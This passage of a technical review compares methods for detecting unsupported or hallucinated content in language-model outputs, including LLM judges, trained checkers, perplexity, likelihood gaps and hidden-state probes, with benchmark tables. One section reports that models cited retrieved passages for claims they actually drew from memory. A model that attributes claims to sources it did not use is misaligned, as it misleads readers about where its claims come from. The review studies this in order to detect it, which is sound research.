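| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |

The weaker checkers did better with short claims, while the stronger ones did better with the full summary. The general models had different prompts in the two columns, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern fits the argument for judges, since a model that reads well has less need for the text to be split in advance.

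### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara uses HHEM to score the summarisers on its public leaderboard, so the leaderboard can only be as good as HHEM. In work done largely at Vectara, Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarised by ten different models. Human annotators labelled an error "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or added unsupported information, "benign" if the article lacked the information but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if they could not tell.

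HHEM's balanced accuracy on whole summaries in FaithBench was 52.6, barely better than guessing. This test is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because FaithBench chose articles on which HHEM and several other detectors disagreed. But HHEM averaged only 65.8 over all four collections.

Tamber and colleagues' replacement, FaithJudge, is an LLM judge whose prompt contains other models' summaries of the same article. With each summary come the annotators' notes, which mark the unsupported words, point to the relevant part of the source and give the label. In the test, the judge saw nine annotated summaries and gave a verdict on the tenth. These were the results for summaries that the annotators had labelled either unwanted or fully consistent:

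| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM, claim by claim | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, no annotated examples | 65.9 |
| o3-mini, no annotated examples | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o with FaithJudge | 79.5 |
| o3-mini with FaithJudge | 84.0 |

With o3-mini, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Adding more annotated examples to the prompt helped it catch more errors but also slightly increased false alarms. The method also raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth by about four points on question answering, five on summaries and ten on business descriptions.

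FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more like the human annotators did than the HHEM leaderboard did. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators, while the leaderboard reversed 16. A random order would reverse half the pairs on average. FaithJudge had the advantage of ranking the models on the same summaries that people had labelled, whereas the leaderboard used its own larger set of articles.

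These gains are weak evidence of how well a general model judges unaided, because the judge worked from human notes. People had already compared each article with nine summaries and recorded the mistakes they found. Such notes don't exist for a new document that a user pastes in. The method suits a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles.

Vectara still uses a trained detector, a commercial version of HHEM, to score the summaries on its main leaderboard, with the usual threshold of 0.5. As of May 2026 this version was HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* objects that LLM judges are slow and expensive, and warns of an "echo chamber" when one language model grades another. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine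 and technology. Refusals do not count as errors, but the leaderboard reports how often each model answers.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, so the models with higher rates may have misread the articles more often or may just have added more true background. Vectara's announcement includes no comparison with human labels on the new articles.

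### Describing each error

A single verdict on a summary is easier to get right than a full list of its errors. To test judges on the harder task, Peisakhovsky and colleagues built FINAL, a benchmark of 1,405 news summaries, 1,121 of which contain errors. They described each error in a short piece of ordinary language. For the ferry sentence, the description might be "The summary says 100 passengers, but the source gives 95 passengers and 5 crew." Marking only the words "100 passengers" would leave it unclear whether the number or the noun is wrong, and labelling the claim "unsupported" would be even less specific.

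The researchers started from an older dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each summary. The explanations needed many repairs, which the researchers made themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. They then had a language model propose errors that the original annotators had missed, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This raised the number of identified errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries labeled consistent in the older dataset, 128 contained an error.

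The test covered four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o also matched the models' error descriptions to the reference list, and its matches agreed well with human ones (precision 0.95, recall 0.92). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.67. It found about two-thirds of the listed errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not on the list.

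Asking for the errors directly worked better than more structured procedures. With written reasoning, the four models averaged an F1 of 0.60 when asked this way. Splitting each summary into facts and checking them one at a time gave 0.55. Asking first whether the summary had any error, and for details only if the answer was yes, gave 0.54, because the models were too hesitant to report an error at the first step and missed faulty summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also used the error lists to judge whole summaries, counting a summary as faulty if the model reported any error. These verdicts had a higher F1 than the models' direct yes-or-no answers, so someone who only wants a verdict may still do better to ask for a list of errors.

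In the two most common kinds of false alarm, the judge either failed to draw an inference that the text allows or reported something the summary left out. An example of the second would be marking "All 95 passengers fell ill" as wrong because it doesn't mention the crew. The prompt told the models to check only facts that appear in the summary, so the second mistake is a failure to follow instructions.

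### True additions that judges accept

The errors that all four models missed most often were true statements absent from the source. In one example, the article mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid but doesn't name the asteroid, and the summary correctly calls it Ryugu. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that the models let such details pass because they match what the models learned in training.

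To test this, annotators replaced the true additions that judges had missed with similar but false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The judges caught 88.1% of the false versions. They would probably have caught some of the original additions on a second attempt, since the test included only errors they had missed once, but that can hardly explain a figure this high. The source supports neither the true nor the false version, so a judge that relied on the source alone would have treated them alike.

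Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, studied the same weakness by inserting errors into summaries. They took correct news summaries and added a description of a person, place or organisation. For example, "Belfast" became either "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" or "Belfast, a city in America". The 1,336 summaries were divided about evenly into those with a true addition, a false addition and no addition, and the judge had to classify each one. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random answers. Prompting it to reason step by step hardly changed its overall score, and made it more likely to classify a true addition as no hallucination.

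Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, the model had judged the summary free of hallucination because it either used its own knowledge or treated the addition as part of the article. Greater size did not help, since a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters did no better than one with 32 billion.

The F1 of 0.46 understates how well GPT-4o checks support, because the task also required it to classify each addition as true or false. A judge that classified a true addition as false lost points, even though it had correctly identified the addition as unsupported by the article. The 19 accepted summaries are the more relevant result.

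Two remedies help somewhat. In one, the judge retrieves evidence from both the article and an outside knowledge source before it decides. The better of two such procedures corrected 11 of the 19 cases. The other remedy is to include in the judge's prompt true additions that people have marked as unsupported. FaithJudge does this, but it still passed 50 of the 84 summaries that annotators had labelled benign. A detector trained on RAGTruth may have an advantage here, because its training labels count true additions as errors.

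A judge that fills gaps in the source from its training data is a bigger problem in some uses than in others. Few readers of a news summary would object if it included an asteroid's correct name that the source left out, but where the source is the authority, the judge should rely only on the source.

### Dependence on the prompt and the model

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. On FINAL, Claude's F1 was 0.40 with a plain prompt and 0.67 with one that told it to reason first. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison, the average balanced accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 67.4 to 75.3 when they replaced one published prompt with another. A score therefore applies only to that combination of model and prompt, and anyone who changes either has to test the judge again.

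The choice of judge also affects the result. Tamber and colleagues had three models apply FaithJudge to the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini itself flagged 31 of them, o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71. Gemini was also lenient with the other models' responses, and it ranked o3-mini slightly above itself. All three judges, including Llama, ranked Llama last. The echo chamber that Vectara warns of didn't distort this small ranking much, but the absolute error rates can't be compared across judges.

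Taking a majority vote of several judges is one remedy, but it multiplies the cost and the results are mixed. A vote of these three raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries from 84.9 with o3-mini alone to 88.0, but lowered it on question answering from 85.4 to 83.8.

### Cost and decision models

Cost was the main argument for small trained checkers in 2024, when GPT-4 cost several hundred times as much as MiniCheck for nearly the same accuracy. Decision models, which choose between fixed answers and return a probability for each, have since given supporters of general judges a cheaper option. In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared five of them with gpt-6-sol, a general model that writes text. One of their tests used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained unsupported content. For the three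 best judges, the results were:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False positives | Cost per 1,000 responses | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (Perplexity) | 82.7 | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.3 |
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 82.5 | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.3 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7 | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.0 |

The three are level on balanced accuracy, but they would be very different to work with. A reviewer using pplx would see few false alarms but miss almost a third of the faulty responses. A reviewer using gpt-6-sol would miss very few faulty responses but have to reread more than a quarter of the sound ones. Some of those false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked, in which case gpt-6-sol's score is too low.

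Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict and a probability without an explanation, and tried only one prompt for each task. The results on FINAL suggest that a general model does better when it reasons in writing first, so this comparison may understate how well gpt-6-sol can do. Reasoning would also widen the gap in cost.

Decision models vary much more than the top three do. Gpt-6-sol beat the best decision model by about four points on contradictions within a text and about eight on violated instructions, but it beat the weakest by about 19 and 25. Gpt-6-luna had the highest balanced accuracy of all six judges at spotting fabricated facts without a source, 82.7, but scored only 64.0 on RAGTruth, so a model that is good at one kind of checking may not be good at the other.

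All six judges were overconfident on average, and gpt-6-sol was among the worst. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, its confidence was at least 90% in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. Most of the decision models made a smaller share of their mistakes at that confidence level, which makes their probabilities more useful for sending only doubtful cases to a more expensive judge.

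## Does a confident sentence rest on the source or on memory?

A sentence can have low perplexity because the source makes its words easy to predict, as with "The ferry carried 95 passengers", or because the model learned the fact in training, as with "Oslo is the capital of Norway". Perplexity is therefore useful for detecting unsupported statements only if the model rarely adds confident statements from memory that are missing from the source, which may depend on the quality of the retrieved passages.

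### Perplexity with good and poor retrieval

Ansari and Agrahari tested this in October 2026 in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* Four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, answered questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, two question sets based on Wikipedia, using retrieved passages in the input. The researchers created errors by having the model make one unsupported change to an answer, such as a different date, a false link between two retrieved facts or a plausible extra detail. They kept the result only if an LLM judge labelled it unsupported. They also matched supported and unsupported answers by word count, because length alone can reveal planted errors, as it does in HaluEval. After matching, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53.

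Perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set, while the best of BERTScore, an NLI model and LettuceDetect reached 0.68 to 0.84. These results are strong, but the design favours perplexity. The supported answers were ordinary output, which has a high probability almost by definition, while the errors came from an instruction to depart from that output. The probabilities were computed without this instruction, so the changed words were bound to get low probabilities.

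They then cut retrieval to the single best passage and collected the errors that arose without any prompting. In two cases the score reversed:

| Model and questions | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B), HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 |
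| Qwen2.5 (14B), SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 |

Ansari and Agrahari explain that when the passage lacks the decisive fact, the model can complete the answer from memory and assign it a high probability. With a second passage, perplexity worked again.

With one passage, only 29 answers were supported in the first case and seven in the second. The 95% intervals (0.18 to 0.40 and 0.07 to 0.40) both exclude 0.5, so the reversals are probably real, but their size is uncertain. They are also the two most striking of the five single-passage cases. For Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, perplexity scored between 0.62 and 0.66 with two to four passages, so retrieving more passages does not always make it a good detector.

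Memory is only one cause of the reversal. Some of the unsupported answers were refusals that repeated names found in the question but not in the passage. These refusals consist of stock phrases and copied names, so they have low perplexity whatever facts the model has memorized. Labelling refusals differently might have weakened the reversal.

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, describes a similar pattern with partial evidence. On 160 questions that each needed three facts, Lathkar added the correct facts to the prompt one at a time and measured how well a confident tone predicted that a better retrieval system would have improved the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. The fall is plausible, but the initial rise is small enough to be chance with 160 questions. Confidence here also means few hedging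 phrases and many names, which is a different measure from word probabilities.

The best check on the result from planted errors is RAGTruth, where errors arose in ordinary use. Ansari and Agrahari used the same four models to score 875 of its answers to questions. Perplexity averaged 0.584, and the distance between the embeddings of answer and source reached only 0.519. They take the perplexity figure as confirmation that the earlier result does not depend on planted errors. It looks more like evidence that most of that result does depend on them, although the four models had not written these answers, which also weakens perplexity.

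Perplexity can also fail when a model scores its own answers, as in *LUMINA*'s test on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.54 for Mistral-7B, 0.46 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Llama-2-13B. HalluRAG sometimes supplies irrelevant passages on purpose, which fits Ansari and Agrahari's explanation.

### Scoring a sentence with and without its source

The usual reply is to compute the probabilities twice, once with the source in the input and once without it. If a model can produce a sentence from memory, removing the source should make little difference. The likelihood gap of a sentence with n tokens is

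gap = (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | source, question, earlier words) − log p(yₜ | question, earlier words)]

where yₜ is the tth token. A low gap counts as a sign of risk. The scorer need not be the generator. With invented average log-probabilities, the method might give these results for the ferry item:

| Sentence | With source | Without source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ferry carried 95 passengers." (supported) | −0.5 | −2.9 | 2.4 |
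| "Oslo is the capital of Norway." (added) | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "All 100 passengers on board fell ill." (contradicted) | −0.4 | −2.3 | 1.9 |

Perplexity uses only the first column of numbers and would rate the sentence about Norway as the safest of the three, while the gap correctly rates it as the riskiest. But the contradicted sentence also has a large gap, because the source makes "100", "on board" and "fell ill" much easier to predict even though it doesn't support the sentence as a whole.

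The idea is several years old. Bouke traces it to CoCo, a 2021 method that masked the relevant parts of an article and measured how far the probability of a summary fell. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied it to chatbot replies. For a reply r, a document d and the conversation so far h, their score is

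log [P(r | d, h) / P(r | h)]

This is the pointwise mutual information between reply and document, given the conversation. It equals the likelihood gap multiplied by the number of tokens. On BEGIN, a collection of replies with human labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.907, while word overlap and BERTScore reached about 0.80. Leaving out the conversation lowered it to 0.861, because a reply such as "Yes, in 1998" is hard to assess without the question. These results may overstate how well the measure detects errors, because Nandwani and colleagues grouped generic replies, which BEGIN labels separately, with unsupported ones. A generic reply like "That sounds fun" is about as likely with or without the document, so it scores low even though it contains no error.

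Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare perplexities instead. They ignore function words and any word that appears in the question, since the source would hardly affect those, and they average the inverse probabilities of the remaining words. With P_E as the average without the source and P_C as the average with it, their score simplifies to

ConSens = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

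The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that the source made the answer more likely. In one example, a model is asked what David Baker is known for and calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. The score is based on the words "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". Their average is 3,978 without a source and 186 with a passage about a scientist who designs proteins. The difference divided by the sum is 3,792/4,164, which gives a score of 0.91. With a passage about a footballer of the same name, the score is −0.94.

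The protein passage doesn't describe Baker as a biochemist or a computational biologist. Many readers would infer both, but a strict annotator might mark them as additions. The score is high because the passage makes those words more likely, which can happen even when it doesn't support them.

The main tests of ConSens change the evidence instead of using labelled errors, so they don't settle this. In one, Vankov and colleagues scored answers to 657 biomedical questions against the full abstract and against the same abstract without the two sentences that the question was about. ConSens distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a GPT-4 judge and 0.68 for embedding similarity. This is good evidence that the score detects dependence on specific sentences and doesn't just measure similarity.

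### Sentences instead of whole answers

These earlier methods give one score to a whole summary, reply or answer. Bouke (2026) computed the gap for each sentence, using six scorers that had not written any of the responses. On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the scorer, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity.

Bouke also gave every sentence the average gap of its whole answer, to isolate the effect of the smaller unit. With the largest scorer, the AUROC was 0.745 with sentence gaps and 0.690 with answer gaps. Sentence gaps also did better on meeting summaries (0.700 against 0.668) and on short answers to questions (0.603 against 0.535). Averaging over an answer hides one bad sentence among several good ones, as it does in SummaC and BERTScore. Even for detecting whether a RAGTruth answer contained any error, the lowest sentence gap worked better than the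 mean (0.814 against 0.736). The strongest trained checker and an LLM judge still ranked the sentences more accurately than the gaps did.

The same method can help locate the evidence. Bouke split each source into five chunks, removed them one at a time, and recorded the largest fall in the sentence's average log-probability. For "The ferry carried 95 passengers", removing the first sentence of the ferry item would cause a large fall, while removing the second would change little, so a reviewer would know to check the first. Three annotators checked the chunk chosen for each of 120 supported sentences. The chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. Removing single chunks improved detection only slightly. A classifier with all the measurements reached 0.763, compared with 0.745 for the gap alone.

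Removing chunks one at a time also fails when two chunks contain the same fact, because one of them always remains. If the evidence is spread across several chunks, each removal may lower the sentence's probability only slightly. Bouke's other main failure occurs when an unsupported sentence is on the same topic as the source. Removing the source makes the sentence less likely, so it looks supported, as happened with the contradicted ferry sentence. Even so, Bouke's best classifier detected contradictions and additions about equally well, at 0.777 and 0.770. It also used perplexity, which may have caught wrong words that the gap missed.

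Facts that the scorer can already predict without the source cause the opposite error. If the ferry item did mention that Oslo is the capital of Norway, the sentence about Norway would be supported, but its gap would still be close to zero. Bouke attributes the poor result on short answers to this. Another possible reason is that the sources for those answers were the longest, and the scorer received only part of the text in about a quarter of cases.

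If memorized knowledge causes the problem, larger scorers should do worse because they have more of it, but the evidence is mixed. When Vankov and colleagues used ConSens to find which of three retrieved documents an answer depended on, the AUROC fell from 0.88 with a one-billion-parameter scorer to 0.82 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But Bouke's results improved slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. A larger model may use the source better, by enough to offset the harm from its extra knowledge.

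### Signals from inside the model

The likelihood gap uses only the probability of the word that was written. *LUMINA* compares two full distributions over the next word, one computed with the retrieved documents and the other with random documents. Its distance measure accounts for how similar words are, so a shift from "ill" to "sick" counts for less than a shift from "ill" to "rich". A large distance means the retrieved documents influenced the choice of word.

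*LUMINA* also estimates the use of memory. After each layer, one can convert the hidden state into a provisional prediction of the next word. If the final word becomes likely only in the late layers, the method treats this as a sign that the model has added knowledge of its own. With E for the influence of the documents and I for the memory signal, the risk score for a word is

λI − (1 − λ)E

with λ set to 0.5. When models scored their own answers, the average over the words reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG, where perplexity had done so badly. Both signals also behaved as expected in aggregate. For example, the memory signal was higher when models answered without documents. But a late prediction is ambiguous for any single word, since a model might also settle late because the source is hard to interpret.

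*CORTEX* uses the hidden states themselves. An open model processes the question and the finished answer twice, with and without the source. For each token i, the difference is

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with source) − hᵢ(without source)

A trained classifier uses these differences to predict which tokens are unsupported. Like the likelihood gap, the differences can be small when a token repeats earlier parts of the answer. Once an answer has mentioned 95 passengers, a later "of those 95" is easy to predict from the answer alone, so removing the source hardly affects it. To correct for this, *CORTEX* averages the differences of earlier answer tokens, weighted by token i's attention to them, and subtracts this average from Δhᵢ. The classifier receives both the original difference and the remainder. A final step smooths the scores, because annotators mark continuous stretches of text.

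On RAGTruth's questions, the token-level AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94, but average precision is more informative here because few tokens are unsupported. With Qwen as the open model, average precision was 0.473 with the simple difference, 0.534 with the correction and 0.594 with smoothing, compared with 0.458 for the best detector that processed the answer only with its source. Comparing the two conditions therefore explains only a little of the improvement by itself, and much of the rest comes from the correction and the smoothing. Unlike the plain likelihood gap, *CORTEX* also needs training data with unsupported words marked.

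### Changing a value in the source

All of these tests label a statement by whether the source supports it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, asked in November 2026 where a statement came from. The two questions can have different answers. If the source includes the fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway, it supports the sentence even when the model wrote it from memory. Their procedure makes the origin visible:

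1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a year or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. It replaces this value throughout the passages with a false one.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original value, it used memory.

The researchers discarded answers that gave neither value, and most of those that gave both. In one case, they changed the founding year of the Seljuk Empire in the passages to 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited passages that no longer contained that year. In another case, it followed the passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

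Five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model made between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims from memory. In the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, so readers could not take a citation as evidence that a claim came from the source.

These rates depend on how believable the planted value is. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 4.6% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's claims came from memory, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving sensibly. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, where retrieved passages rarely contain such large errors. An earlier version of the procedure left the original value in passage titles,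 which roughly doubled the measured rates.

### Why the NLI models missed an outright mismatch

After the substitution, no passage contained the remembered value, so a claim from memory conflicted with its source. Even so, an NLI model's AUROC for identifying these claims averaged only 0.51 over the six generators, and three other NLI models did little better. When Abbas and colleagues checked claims by the 7-billion-parameter model against the cited passage alone, the AUROC was 0.53. The cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases from memory and in 96.5% of the cases that followed the passages.

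They attribute the failure to a model answering from memory and citing a passage that agrees with its answer. This makes sense in ordinary retrieval, where memory and passage usually agree and a support checker has nothing to flag. It cannot explain this experiment, because the substitution had removed that agreement.

Shared words are a more likely cause. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which NLI models relied heavily on word overlap, and a sentence about the Seljuk Empire with one different year still shares most of its words with the passage. The NLI model also often missed support where it existed, with an average entailment score of 0.21 for claims that followed the passages and 0.33 for claims from memory. The planted values may have contributed, since a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 probably contains other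 details that don't fit that date.

The result is therefore evidence against general NLI models more than against checking whether a source supports a statement. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for its trained detector when the context contradicted what the model had learned, close to the result for MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version. Abbas and colleagues used different data, but a good checker seems unlikely to miss a wrong year as often as their NLI models did.

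### What a model knows and what it uses

Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better. The change in entropy at the disputed word identified claims from memory with an average AUROC of 0.79. ConSens, which averages over the sentence, reached 0.70, and removing one passage at a time reached 0.61. This agrees with Bouke's finding that smaller units help. But in real use, the disputed word isn't known in advance. Scoring every number in an answer and keeping the most suspicious one lowered the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.76 to 0.67.

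When measured only with the passages present, neither the probability of the disputed word nor the entropy at that position did clearly better than chance in five of the six models. This is the problem with perplexity, because once the passage is in the input, a model can give a remembered value the same high probability as a copied one.

Nearly all the detector's information came from the model's predictions without the passages, which show what the model can recall. But a model can recall a value without relying on it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without any passage, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. The detector's AUROC on these 220 claims was only 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what the model could recall instead of what it used, and is too inaccurate to act on.

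They tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, so hidden states may contain better evidence of whether the model used the source. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of a hidden state that have almost no direct effect on the next word. They shuffled these parts between token positions in four layers of Qwen3-8B. When the passage contained a planted false fact, the model then preferred the passage's answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. Its recall of facts without a passage fell by at most two percentage points. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%.

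Their detector, DarkLens, measures how much of each hidden state lies in these parts and combines this with a memory signal. It processes the text only once, with the source present. On one set of news summaries it beat *LUMINA* for all six models tested. The labels in that set record whether the source supports a statement, so the result doesn't show whether DarkLens can detect that a model took a fact from the source when the fact was already in the model's memory.

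## Which signal ranks unsupported text best on identical inputs?

Published AUROCs for perplexity run from 0.20 to 0.91, depending on who ran the test and how, so lining up numbers from separate papers says little about which method is best. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put the reason in a formula. A detector's score on a benchmark is

score = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

where d is the detector and x, y and E are the input, the output and the evidence. Π converts the detector's result into the benchmark's unit, for example by reducing word scores to one score per response, and the metric μ compares the result with the label ℓ. To learn how good d is, one has to hold everything else fixed.

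Separate papers seldom test detectors on the same inputs. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark OpenHalDet, list how the detectors they reran were originally tested. SelfCheckGPT was tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and SAPLMA on short true and false statements about cities, animals and companies. HaloScope, which uses hidden states as SAPLMA does, was first tested on trivia and conversational questions answered by Llama 2 and OPT.

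The choice of metric alone can move a detector's score from 0 to 1. Suppose annotators mark "100 passengers" in the ferry sentence and a detector marks only "passengers". The F1 is 0 if spans must match exactly, 0.67 if scored by word, 0.83 by character, and 1 by sentence. Belikova and Rykov show a similar case in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

They also measured the effect on 154 real outputs that several people had annotated, treating one person's marks as the prediction and the others' as the reference. Character F1 averaged 0.65 when the reference was the text that a majority had marked, and 0.57 when it was all the text that anyone else had marked. A measure that accepts any prediction lying inside a marked span rose from 0.41 to 0.75 under the same change, so the direction of the effect depends on the metric.

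A handful of recent comparisons do give every detector the same texts and labels. None of them covers all the methods.

### Single sentences

Bouke compared the likelihood gap with perplexity and five other methods on the same sentences. All text from one source went into either the development set or the test set, so no classifier could benefit from having seen a test document before. The RAGTruth test set has 1,591 sentences, 213 of them unsupported. Bouke also checked the results on TofuEval, which contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench, which contains short answers to mostly biomedical questions.

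One of the methods, ContextCite, removes random parts of the source and fits a linear model to estimate how much each part raises a sentence's probability. The judge was a general model with 14 billion parameters that gave a probability of support for each sentence. These are the AUROCs, with a 14-billion-parameter scorer for perplexity and the gap:

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
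| Perplexity | 0.657 | not reported | not reported |
| NLI on chunks of the source | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap features, perplexity and length in a classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge came first on all three. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck and the judge lead the classifier by more than sampling error, but AlignScore's lead is within it.

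MiniCheck scored 0.831 when it checked each sentence against the whole source, but 0.792 when it was given one chunk at a time. AlignScore's score fell by a similar amount. One would expect such a drop when the evidence is split up.

On RAGBench, every signal except the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.67. MiniCheck compares the sentence with the source, so the scorer's memory, which is Bouke's explanation for the gap's poor result there, cannot explain MiniCheck's poor result. Bouke's limit of 1,800 tokens per source may be the larger cause, because a checker cannot find support in text that was cut from its input.

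### What the accuracy costs

Bouke estimated the computation per sentence in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs):

| Method | GFLOPs per sentence | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, whole source | 717 | 0.831 |
| Classifier with gap features, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| LLM judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

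Bouke stresses that the small scorer needs a forty-seventh of the judge's computation. That is less impressive next to MiniCheck, which has an AUROC 0.114 higher than the small scorer's gap and needs 1.7 times as much computation, still only a twenty-eighth of the judge's. The gap's remaining advantage is that it doesn't require training a checker. That could matter for a language or a type of document without labelled examples, but all three of Bouke's corpora are in English.

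### Whether the signals add up

A weak detector can still be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. Bouke tested this by training a logistic regression on each checker's score together with the six gap features. As a control, a second regression received perplexity and length instead. On RAGTruth the AUROCs were:

| Checker | Alone | With gap features | With perplexity and length |
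|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on chunks | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.736 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| AlignScore on chunks | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| MiniCheck on chunks | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.792 |
| MiniCheck, whole source | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.823 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.798 |

Adding the gap features raised the scores of the four weaker checkers by 0.03 to 0.07 but did not improve the two strongest. With these features, MiniCheck scored almost exactly the same on chunks as it does on the whole source. The gap uses the full source, so the features may mostly restore what chunking had lost.

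The last row is a reason for some caution about the negative result. Adding perplexity and length lowered the judge's AUROC by 0.055, although a good method of combining scores would have ignored useless inputs. The regression therefore discards information, and a better method might still find a small gain for the judge. On TofuEval, the gap features lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851, and on RAGBench they did not significantly improve any checker.

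### Whole responses

Bouke left out LettuceDetect because its released version had learned from RAGTruth, and also left out detectors that need the generator's internal states. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, included both kinds of method, trained detectors and probes, in a toolkit that gives them a common interface. They scored whole RAGTruth responses instead of sentences. The probes used the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a model that had not written the responses, and the same model also served as a judge, once with only a prompt and once after LoRA training on the corpus. The AUROCs were:

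| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa encoder, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT encoder, fine-tuned | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Best probe for each task | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

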